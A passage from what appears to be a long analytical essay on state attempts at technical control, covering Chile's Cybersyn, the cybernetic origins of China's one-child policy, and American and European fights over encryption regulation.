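A set of programs called Cyberstride checked the figures. Engineers studied each factory and chose roughly a dozen indicators, such as its stocks of raw materials, its energy use and the share of workers who came in that day, a rough measure of morale. Cyberstride used Bayesian statistics to judge whether an unusual reading was a passing anomaly, a sudden lasting change or the start of a trend. This method updates the probability of each explanation as new evidence arrives. The government could then concentrate on the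 industries in most trouble without waiting for thick monthly or yearly reports.

The third part was an economic simulator in which officials could try out long-term policies before adopting them, but it remained experimental. The fourth was the operations room, which appears in almost every article about the project. It had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests and wall screens that showed the state of the economy. Beer wanted people who could not type, including factory workers, to be able to use it. The displays looked more automatic than they were, because designers made many of the slides by hand.

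Beer expressed most indicators as ratios. He divided what a factory was producing by what it could produce immediately if everything ran well, and called the result productivity. Suppose a cement plant could make 100 tonnes a day and normally makes 75 to 90, for a productivity of 0.75 to 0.90. On Monday it makes only 60 tonnes, so its productivity falls to 0.60. Cyberstride calculates that the drop is probably more than a passing anomaly and sends a warning to the plant's own managers.

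The plant and the company above it have agreed to allow up to three days to fix a problem of this kind. If a mechanic repairs the kiln on Tuesday, nobody higher up receives a warning. If output is still too low on Thursday, the system alerts the company, which might send a spare part or cover the plant's orders from somewhere else. The company has its own time limit, after which the warning goes to the sector. Beer called these warnings *algedonic* signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because a body also alerts the brain to pain without describing every cell involved.

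The delay protects the plant's autonomy by giving its managers a fair chance to solve the problem before a superior interferes. It also saves superiors from reading hundreds of trivial reports. A shorter delay would give the centre more power over the factory, so the balance between them depends on who sets it.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners began a national strike, intending to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the telex network in a way its designers had not planned. Officials at a command centre with twenty telex machines found out which roads were open, tracked the available trucks and directed fuel and raw materials to where they were needed most.

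Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike, which is plausible for a national network, although the figure comes from the system's designer. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, later said that the network had helped the government supply Santiago with only about 200 trucks while 40,000 truckers were on strike. This better-known claim is less reliable, because it rests on one official's memory and leaves out the trains and volunteers that also moved goods. Medina accepts that the network helped the government survive, but the strike ended in early November only after Allende had brought the head of the army, General Carlos Prats, into his cabinet as interior minister.

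The network's success in the strike is also weak evidence for Beer's model, because officials used the network to send ordinary typed messages to people who could act on them. They did not need the statistical software or the simulator for this, and a government with a good telephone system might have done nearly as well.

Flores concluded from the strike that the system, though still useful, could not cure inflation, restore foreign credit or stop a coup. Beer instead became more ambitious, and in December he proposed extending cybernetic regulation from production to distribution and consumption.

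### The charge of central control

Most people outside the project first heard about Cybersyn in January 1973, when *The Observer* in London reported that a computer was running Chile. The opposition magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. *New Scientist* suggested that, if the system worked, Beer would have created one of the most powerful weapons in history. Herbert Grosch, an American computing expert, called the concept "beastly", though he doubted that Chile could have built it.

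Beer answered in a lecture that February, saying that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power" and that his systems were the people's tools. He could point out that Cybersyn took only a few indicators from each factory and had to warn the factory first. He also thought the usual choice between centralisation and decentralisation was false, since an organisation with no autonomy would be too slow to survive and one with no centre would fall apart.

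Critics who spoke of a computer running Chile in 1973 greatly overestimated what Cybersyn could do. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), the standard history of the project, explains that Chile never fully implemented it. By May 1973 it covered about a quarter of the nationalised companies to some degree, and its data often arrived late. It tracked factories and did not keep files on citizens.

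The critics had a better case about the design. Every factory sent its figures to Santiago before the software determined whom to warn. Officials there therefore already had the information that the delay was supposed to keep from them, and only a rule in the software stopped them from looking at it immediately. They could have shortened the delay, narrowed the normal range or asked for the raw figures, and a factory could not have appealed to a court or independent body. American pilots who report their mistakes have much stronger protection, because NASA keeps their names from the FAA.

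Beer had a reply to this in Ashby's rule. Officials who tried to run every factory from Santiago would have more detail than they could handle and make worse decisions, so shortening the delays would be foolish. This is a sound argument about efficiency, but Soviet ministries had been overloaded with detail for decades without giving up their powers. A government could also use detailed information selectively. It could leave most factories alone and still put pressure on one whose workers had voted in a way it disliked, which would take little capacity.

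### How far workers took part

Beer's strongest claim for the system was that workers would control its use. He recommended that they design the models of their own factories because they knew the plants best. Medina found that this rarely happened. Government engineers usually built the models and often dealt with managers and technical staff. Some engineers did consult workers' committees, but they tended to explain their decisions rather than ask what the workers wanted. Many workers never heard of the project.

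Time was part of the reason, since Beer had promised the first results within four months and consulting workers at dozens of companies would have taken longer. Class and training also mattered, because many of the engineers were used to giving instructions on a factory floor. The technology allowed the engineers to do what Beer asked but did not require it. If managers kept control of a model that workers had built, it might even have weakened the workers' position, because the managers would have needed their knowledge less.

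By April 1973 Beer could see that some of his colleagues wanted the telex network and the software without the changes in management that he considered essential. He wrote a paper warning that if people took the invention apart in this way, its tools could become instruments of oppression. He had effectively conceded the critics' main point, that the equipment was compatible with the factories' autonomy but could not guarantee it. The management changes that protected the factories were also the easiest part to leave out.

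Glushkov had noticed a similar problem in his own institute. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in January 1982 shortly before he died, he described a principle of "decentralized responsibility", under which he gave each deputy an area and refused to overrule individual decisions, even when he thought they were wrong. Although he had designed OGAS with three levels, he said the principle worked with two levels of management but not with three or more, because his deputies could not leave their own subordinates alone. The subordinates' autonomy depended on the self-restraint of their superiors.

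Cybersyn was never tested under a government that wanted to abuse it. A second truck strike began in the winter of 1973, and by mid-August twenty people had died in the violence around it. The government could still use the telex network to find out which roads were open, but not to protect the drivers. A few days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace, for reasons the historian Eden Medina could not establish.

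The armed forces attacked the palace on 11 September, and Allende died there. The new military government imprisoned Flores for three years, dismantled the operations room and returned most of the nationalised companies to private owners. It had little use for a system designed to manage state industry, and it did not rely on such a system to kill or forcibly disappear more than three thousand people.

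## Control theory and China's one-child policy

Beer and Glushkov wanted to regulate factories, while China's leader, Mao Zedong, had wanted to plan births. In 1957 he complained that the government had plans for cloth, tables and steel but "no plan for producing humans", and he suggested a ministry of birth control. Two decades later a group of Chinese missile scientists worked out how to calculate such a plan. They treated the population as a system that the government could steer by changing the number of children per woman. In September 1980 the Communist Party called on its members to have only one child each.

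China had almost a billion people and was very poor, so its leaders had reason to worry about population growth. But growth was already slowing. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, fell from almost six around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

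Much of that fall came from compulsion. Under a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", the government made couples marry late and wait at least four years between births. City families could have two children and rural families three. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. The missile scientists therefore provided a reason to go much further with coercion that was already in use.

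### How a missile scientist took up demography

Song Jian had studied cybernetics and military science in Moscow. In 1975 he visited a technical university in the Netherlands, where the young mathematician Geert Jan Olsder showed him around. According to Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, the two men ran out of things to talk about and went to the campus bar, where Olsder described some work on population growth. They met again in 1978 at a congress of control engineers in Helsinki. Olsder says he learned only in 2008 that Song had used his model.

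Olsder and his colleagues had imagined an island with no migration and the wrong mix of ages, and asked what birth rate would correct the mix. They were inspired by the Club of Rome, which had sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study warning that population and industry would outrun the earth's resources. According to Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*, Olsder's paper set aside "the social and political problems" of managing a population. It also warned that the optimal birth rate might unbalance the ages and cause economic and social trouble in the meantime.

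### People as a state vector

An engineer guiding a missile keeps a list of numbers, such as its position and speed, that together describe its condition. This list is called a *state vector*. In Song's model, the state vector is the number of people of each age. Write *x*ₐ(*t*) for the number of people aged *a* in year *t*. Two rules give next year's list:

*x*ₐ₊₁(*t*+1) = *s*ₐ × *x*ₐ(*t*)

births(*t*) = β × the sum over all ages of *h*ₐ × *k*ₐ × *x*ₐ(*t*)

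In the first rule, *s*ₐ is the survival rate, the share of people aged *a* who live another year. The survivors move up one place in the list. In the second, *k*ₐ is the share of people that age who are female, and *h*ₐ is the share of a woman's children that she has at that age. The last term, β, is the average number of children per woman. The babies fill the bottom of the list, and the calculation starts again. Planners have little control over survival rates, so the model uses β as the control variable, the number they adjust to move the population towards a target.

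An imaginary island of 1,000 people illustrates how strongly the answer depends on β. It has 550 people under 25, 300 between 25 and 49, and 150 between 50 and 74. Half are female, everyone has their children at 25, and everyone dies at 75. With three children per woman, or 1.5 per person, the 550 young people produce 825 babies over the first 25-year step. The two younger groups each move up an age group and the oldest die, which leaves 825 + 550 + 300 = 1,675 people.

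| Children per woman | Island after 25 years | Island after 50 years | Island after 100 years | Song's group on China in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,675 | 2,613 | 5,878 | 4.26 billion |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,650 | 1,650 | about 1.5 billion |
| 1 | 1,125 | 963 | 241 | about 370 million |

Even with one child per woman, the island's population keeps growing for 25 years because it starts with so many young people. After four generations, or a century, the youngest group is 81 times larger with three children per woman than with one, because the ratio triples with each generation. China's population changes less sharply than the island's, since some people die young and many have children after 25, but the pattern is the same.

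The group also published projections between these. At 2.3 children per woman, roughly its estimate of the current rate, China would have about 2.1 billion people in 2080, and at 1.5 it would have about 780 million. The most alarming figure, 4.26 billion, appears in a Wall Street Journal article that Wenxuecity (2024) republished in Chinese. The arithmetic was sound, but the projection assumed that women would have three children each for a hundred years, when the rate had halved in a decade and was already below three.

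### Where the one-child target came from

Song also calculated the fertility rate at which a population neither explodes nor dies out. *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women* (1981) puts this critical rate at 2.17 for China. The rate is a little above two because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. A two-child limit would therefore have been enough to stop runaway growth, by Song's own figures.

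The case for one child depended on a second number, the optimum population. The group thought China should have about 650 to 700 million people in a century, some 300 million fewer than it had in 1980. At two children per woman, it would have had more than twice the optimum. The group and its allies estimated the optimum by asking how many people China could support at the living standards of rich countries. They considered how many people its land could feed if they ate as much protein as Westerners, its supply of fresh water, and the number of workers that modern farms and factories would need.

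An estimate of this kind divides a guess about resources by a guess about what each person needs. If land and water can feed 700 million people on one diet, they can feed 1.4 billion on a diet that uses half as much. The group also had to guess what farming and industry would be like in 2080. China's population has since passed 1.4 billion, and people there eat far more meat than their grandparents did, partly because of better yields and imports. The 1980 estimate could reasonably have served as a warning about resources, but it was much too uncertain a basis for deciding how many children a family could have.

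Making β the only control also left out the timing of births. Couples who have two children at 30 instead of 25 add fewer people over a century, because fewer generations are born in that time. In the equation, this delay changes *h*ₐ but not β. The 1970s campaign had used delay in this way, but after 1980 officials concentrated on the number of children and neglected the age of marriage. A new marriage law also made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Whyte and colleagues report that earlier marriage accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981, the year after the one-child policy began.

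A population is also harder to measure than a missile. Radar can track a missile continuously, but China had not held a census since 1964. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has studied the policy for decades, told Marketplace (2010) that there were no reliable population data at the time and criticised the "flimsiness" of the model's "empirical foundations". The mathematics also hardly accounted for families' wishes. A related Chinese paper, *Bilinear Optimal Control with Constraints in Population Systems*, seems to include them only as "psychological" constraints on the fertility rate.

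### From Chengdu to the Open Letter

Song's group presented its projections to the country's population specialists at a conference in Chengdu in December 1979. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at the Communist Party school in Shanxi province, argued against a one-child rule at the same conference. He thought peasants would never accept it, because they relied on their children for farm labour and support in old age. He proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and waited several years between births.

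Few others at the conference could challenge Song on technical grounds. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), which reprints part of an article from *Science*, explains that Mao had nearly destroyed the discipline of demography, while most defence scientists kept working. During the Cultural Revolution, military officials had sent Song to a rocket base in the Gobi Desert to keep him safe. He had fast computers and the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. The social scientists had no computers and could not check his equations.

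People did not need mathematics to question the weakest parts of the argument. Anyone could have asked why fertility would stay at three children per woman for a century, or what would happen to a farmer whose only child was a daughter. The episode closely fits Hansen and Nissenbaum's idea of technification. Once the leaders accepted population as a problem for control engineers, Liang's knowledge of villages looked like an amateur's opinion.

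In early 1980 national newspapers published the group's projections, and the Party's Secretariat had its General Office hold meetings on population. Tian Xueyuan, an economist who wrote with Song, took part and recalls drafting the meetings' report to the Secretariat. By his account, then, a supporter of the proposal summarised the debate for the people deciding on it.

The Party published its Open Letter to members of the Party and the Communist Youth League on 25 September. Its forecast was more modest than 4.26 billion. At 2.2 children per couple, the population would reach 1.3 billion in twenty years and pass 1.5 billion in forty. The leaders asked members to set an example by having only one child. They also said the pressure might ease in thirty years and China could then adopt a different policy, but they set no date for a review and named nobody to carry it out.

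### Did the science decide the policy?

In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song persuaded China's leaders that his solution was "the only way out", and that his science broke a political deadlock over how strict the policy should be. The publisher's description of her book *Just One Child* makes the stronger claim that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), she also disputes the usual American view that the policy was simply the product of a repressive communist regime, because its core ideas came from Western science.

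The opposing view is that the leaders had already made their choice and used the science to justify it. The dates partly support this view. According to Whyte and colleagues, leaders were considering a one-child rule in 1978 because they wanted income per person to grow faster. *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, a Chinese essay on the background to the policy, describes the slogan "best one, at most two", which officials were using before Song's work reached them. In December 1979, the month of the Chengdu conference, Vice-Premier Chen Muhua told birth planning officials that "at most two" had been dropped. Sterilisations of women had risen that year from 2.5 million to 5.3 million.

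In *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, the political scientist Tyrene White dates the state's claim to regulate childbearing to the 1950s and its enforcement of birth limits to the early 1970s. Olsder also believes that China would have adopted a similar policy without him, though he has an obvious personal interest in that being true.

Nobody has published a full record of the leaders' discussions, so the question of how much the engineers shaped the policy remains open. Greenhalgh's strongest evidence is about 1980, when the leaders chose a near-universal one-child rule over the two-child alternatives specialists had proposed. Song's projections probably helped to settle that choice, and they certainly made it harder to oppose. But "hijacked" is too strong a word, because the leaders already wanted a stricter policy, which the projections cannot explain, and the engineers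 offered them a way to carry it out.

### Enforcement

The worst year was 1983, for which Whyte and colleagues give official figures of 20.7 million sterilisations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. Resistance was so strong that from 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Fertility dropped in 1980, then rebounded and fluctuated for most of the decade despite the coercion.

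The government then made local Party secretaries responsible for the number of births. An official who missed the target could lose a promotion or even his job, however well the local economy was doing. This worked better, but it also gave officials a reason to hide births, much as Soviet managers had hidden spare capacity.

The sex ratio at birth also rose, from 106 boys per 100 girls in 1978 to 120 in 2000, according to *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018). By 2010 about 500,000 more boys were being born each year than the natural ratio would produce. The one-child policy is an obvious possible cause, since a couple allowed only one child might make sure it was a son, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Parents preferred sons long before 1980, and the ratio began to rise that year, when choosing a baby's sex was still expensive and fertility was roughly flat. The paper considers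 the land reform of the same years as another explanation.

### The two-child trial in Yicheng

OGAS had no regional trial before the Soviet leadership was asked to approve it. Liang got to test his alternative, but only after the national policy was in force. In 1985 Shanxi province let him try it in Yicheng, a county where over 90% of people lived in the countryside. "I proposed a two-child policy to see if people still opposed that," he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Chinese county reins in birth-rate*.

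The trial still imposed strict conditions, which Qin and Wang (2017) list in *Too early or too late*. Rural couples had to wait to marry until three years after the legal minimum age, and the wife had to be at least 24 at the first birth and 30 at the second. They needed a permit for the second child and had to accept sterilisation afterwards. Urban couples and state employees could generally have only one child. In the first decade, more than half of the second children were born without a permit, usually because their parents had not waited long enough.

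Officials had expected a wave of births, but China Daily (2011) reported that 8,430 households, about an eighth of those eligible, had given up their right to a second child by 2011. One mother said she could not afford another child after paying for her son's heart surgery. Shan (2013) called the Yicheng trial a success at controlling population growth because the county's share of Shanxi's population had fallen from 1 per cent in 1982 to 0.87 per cent in 2010. This is weak evidence, because people moving away would also lower the share.

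Qin and Wang made a better comparison by combining other Shanxi counties, weighted so that together they matched Yicheng's birth rate and other characteristics before 1985. This "synthetic" county represented Yicheng as it would have been under the one-child policy. They found no significant difference in births up to 1990. In 2000 and 2010, Yicheng had about two more births a year for every 1,000 people, which they regard as close to the largest effect the change could have had. In a county of 300,000, that would be about 600 babies a year.

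Yicheng also seems to have avoided much of the imbalance between the sexes. County statistics showed 104 boys for every 100 girls, compared with about 118 nationally, according to China Daily (2012). The newspaper also reported that relations between villagers and officials had improved dramatically. But Liang had chosen Yicheng partly because local people supported the trial, so another county might not have done as well. About a dozen other places tried similar rules, and most had dropped them by the early 1990s. *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*, a profile in Sixth Tone, reports that the government ignored the results.

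### The 400 million births

Chinese officials long said that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to an internal study that the national birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998, where it reached 28.4 births per 1,000 people, compared with an actual rate of 15.6. They added up the gap for every year since 1970 and got 338 million births. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, crediting the one-child policy with the results of the earlier campaign.

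To show that China's birth rate would have fallen anyway, Whyte and colleagues looked at sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme. By 1998 the average birth rate in those countries had fallen to 22 per 1,000. This is a strong objection to the straight-line projection, but China's rate was still 6.4 lower, a gap half the size of the official one. Whyte and colleagues argue that China's much faster economic growth would have closed a good part of this gap, and point out that its East Asian neighbours reached very low fertility through growth and voluntary family planning.

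One demographer has since used the critics' sixteen countries to defend a figure as large as the official one. On that comparison, China had 520 million fewer people in 2015 than it would have had without any birth limits since 1971, and the one-child policy accounted for 400 million of them. A comparison with Vietnam, which had a two-child programme, put the total reduction at 360 million. These estimates count missing people, including the children that unborn people would have had, so they are not directly comparable with the commission's count of births. They also depend on how quickly Chinese parents would have chosen smaller families during an extraordinary economic boom, and nobody could observe that.

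The decision of 1980 is better judged by comparing the one-child policy with the two-child limit that Liang proposed. Yicheng offers the best evidence for this comparison. Two extra births per 1,000 people each year, applied crudely to a population of a billion for 35 years, come to about 70 million. The true figure could be quite different, since Yicheng was mostly rural and its city couples were still limited to one child. But if the estimate is roughly right, the harsher rule prevented far fewer births than officials claimed, while subjecting people to campaigns like the one in 1983.

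In October 2015, thirty-five years after the Open Letter, which had mentioned thirty, the government announced the end of the policy. It allowed all couples two children from 1 January 2016. Births rose by 1.3 million that year, which officials took as proof that the change had "worked effectively", as Whyte recounts in *Ending China's One-Child Policy*. Births then fell every year from 2017 to 2023, even though the government raised the limit to three children in 2021, and it is now trying to persuade people to have more. In 2024 United Nations demographers projected that China would have about 633 million people in 2100, slightly below the optimum Song's group had recommended.

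## The American attempt to control encryption, a safety appeal that failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. If the method is sound, its strength depends mostly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but it would need more than two years for 56 bits and about 10²² years for 128. Two people once had to agree on a key in advance, so governments and banks were the main users. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line, which made encryption practical for almost anyone.

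This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and had relied on most of the world using weak encryption or none. The police later worried that a wiretap approved by a judge would pick up only noise. American judges authorised only about a thousand wiretaps a year in the early 1990s, but often in serious cases, and a drug dealer could buy the same encryption as a bank. The fear was reasonable, but encryption also prevents crimes such as fraud and industrial espionage, so weakening it reduces safety as well as privacy.

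### Warnings to researchers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, warning that its members might break arms export law by presenting their work on cryptography at international meetings. The NSA said he acted on his own initiative. Hellman was due to speak with two students at one such meeting that October. He read the students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government did not prosecute anyone.

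The next year it used a 1951 patent law to impose secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and on a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler. They faced prison if they discussed their inventions. Both complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics, meeting at the NSA's request, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement was far milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's power over restricted data, and it might have caught a dangerous disclosure. But researchers could ignore it without penalty. The NSA would also often have had to keep its reasons secret, leaving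 authors unable to judge its requests.

### Software as a weapon

Export law, which classed encryption software as a munition, gave the government a stronger means of control. By the early 1990s companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys but needed a licence for most stronger ones. Many did not want to maintain two versions, so they sold the weaker one to Americans too. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that export controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption at home, although Congress had never restricted its domestic use.

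The rules also produced odd results. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a disk containing the same programs. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, admitting in October 1993 that the government could not control computers sold on the mass market. Software is even harder to control, because copying it costs nothing.

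### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a different bargain, the Clipper chip. It would give telephones much stronger encryption than most people had, with 80-bit keys, while letting the government listen when it had legal authority. This approach is called *key escrow*. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains that each encrypted communication began with a copy of its own key, encrypted with a second key that the government knew.

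That second key was specific to each chip, and the government split it into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, held one part, and the Treasury Department held the other. Investigators with a warrant would ask both for their parts, combine them, and unlock the call. Neither office could listen alone, which protected against one corrupt official. But both offices belonged to the executive branch, as did the agencies that wanted to listen, and no court or outside body held either part.

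The government kept the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, secret. This stopped companies from building compatible telephones without the escrow feature, but it also meant that users couldn't check what they were buying. The government let five outside experts examine Skipjack, and they found no serious weakness, but everyone else had to trust their judgment.

Matt Blaze worked for AT&T, which was making Clipper telephones. In 1994 he tested the system and found a flaw in the escrow feature. The flaw let two people use the chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from unlocking their conversation, though it did not help a stranger listen in. The criminals the chip was meant to catch could have used it to avoid surveillance. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and was still the only technology of its kind. A later version could have fixed the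 flaw, but the public had already rejected the idea. In a poll for TIME and CNN that year, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip after hearing a description of it, and hardly anyone outside the government bought one.

### What people with clearances concluded

Officials often told critics that seeing the secret evidence would change their minds. In November 1993 Congress asked for an independent study, and the National Research Council appointed a committee of sixteen. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired it. The members included retired NSA official Ann Caracristi, former attorney general Benjamin Civiletti, Hellman, and people from banking, telephone and software companies. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the work, and Congress ordered the NSA to cooperate.

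Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. Secrets mattered in particular operations, but the public did not need them to understand why the policy existed or how it should change. This conclusion was much more persuasive than the same statement from outsiders, because these members had seen the classified material. The committee also complained that the government had not fully explained why it had rejected certain alternatives.

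The committee took the agencies' fears seriously and expected encryption to significantly impair some investigations and prosecutions. But it thought that widespread use was inevitable, that encryption would prevent a good deal of crime, and that no law should ban any form of it within the United States. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually, partly to "buy time" for the NSA to adapt.

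The recommendation that products with 56-bit keys should be easy to export was too cautious. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours using a machine that cost less than $250,000, an amount foreign governments could afford.

### Bernstein's lawsuit and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program and a paper about it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The government moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods but still required licences.

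In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with Patel by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence under vague standards, with no firm deadline and no court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something. That is a fair point about a working encryption program, but it doesn't justify a licensing process with no firm deadline.

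The court then withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed the rules. Companies could now sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review, and people could post open source code online if they told the government where it was. Sales to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, remained banned. As in the *Progressive* case, the government gave way before an appeals court could settle the legal question.

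### Why the controls failed

The most obvious reason the attempt failed is that encryption is easy to copy. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which requires a material such as plutonium, encryption requires only a computer and a published method. Americans could legally export printed books containing the source code of the encryption program PGP, and in 1997 volunteers in Norway scanned the books and rebuilt the program.

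This cannot be the whole explanation, because export controls did keep most mass-market products weak for several years. Zimmermann could give his program away, but Microsoft and Netscape had customers and legal exposure to consider, so they obeyed the rules and lost business. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. By then, more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. In Yandle's terms, the privacy campaigners were the Baptists and the software companies were the bootleggers, although this coalition wanted less regulation.

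It also mattered that by the 1990s American universities and companies employed many people who could analyze a government design, whereas China's social scientists could not check Song Jian's equations. The courts probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Another federal judge had ruled against Karn in 1996, and the companies' campaign would have continued even if Bernstein had lost.

Some of the damage continued after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

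### What encryption has cost the police

The agencies were right that encryption would block some investigations. The federal courts' annual wiretap reports recorded nine cases in 2013 in which investigators could not decipher what they had intercepted, and about a hundred in 2016, out of more than 3,000 authorised wiretaps each year. These figures understate the problem, since the police may not request a wiretap they expect to be useless. Locked phones are a larger obstacle. The Manhattan district attorney's office could not carry out about 111 search warrants for iPhones in the year after Apple strengthened their encryption in 2014.

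Other official evidence was less reliable. The FBI repeatedly said it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In 2018 it admitted counting many of them more than once, and the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. In 2016 it had told a court that only Apple could help it open the phone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, but an outside company opened it weeks later. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all of its own specialists before going to court.

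Delays can still be harmful. The FBI took more than four months to open the phones of a gunman who killed three sailors in Pensacola in 2019, and then found his contacts with al-Qaeda. Child protection may be the strongest case for controlling encryption. Reports of suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default. Some of the fall came from a new way of grouping duplicate reports, so encryption can't explain all of it.

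Police can sometimes get encrypted messages without built-in access. French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, in 2020, and by 2023 this had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Built-in access also creates a security risk. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messages. This evidence suggests that the agencies' predictions of a general loss of access were exaggerated, though it does not show how many crimes go unsolved because of encryption.

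### Scanning private messages in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that could have forced messaging services to search even encrypted messages for child abuse material. One way to do this is *client-side scanning*, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. The encryption stays intact, but the phone no longer keeps the message private.

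In November 2025, the EU member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position (Tsai, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, 2025). Critics quoted there feared that the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". In July 2026, the EU adopted temporary rules that allow voluntary scanning until April 2028 but exempt end-to-end encrypted services, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

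Negotiators are now arguing over permanent rules. The Parliament wants to limit searches to specific suspects and require a judge's approval, but the Commission and the governments disagree (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net, 2026) reports from a leaked German cable that at least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. Software can match known images quite reliably, but it has to guess whether a new image or a conversation is criminal. If people send ten billion messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will raise 100,000 false alarms a day.

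Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the German Bar Association has warned this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December 2026 but remain far apart.

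The abuse is real, and Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 videos of it that civil society groups had found on TikTok. But TikTok is largely public, so the videos support searching TikTok more than searching encrypted messages. A German civil liberties group says the Commission's own assessment does not make clear whether mass scanning is proportionate.

### The unexplained seeds

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help secure much of the web. Most of the commonly used ones have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*. The designers got *b* by putting a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Anyone could check that *b* came from the seed, but the NSA had supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from.

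If the NSA had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, and the result would have looked random. The best-known explanation for the seeds was innocent. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts NSA employee Jerry Solinas's recollection that they came from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find the phrase.

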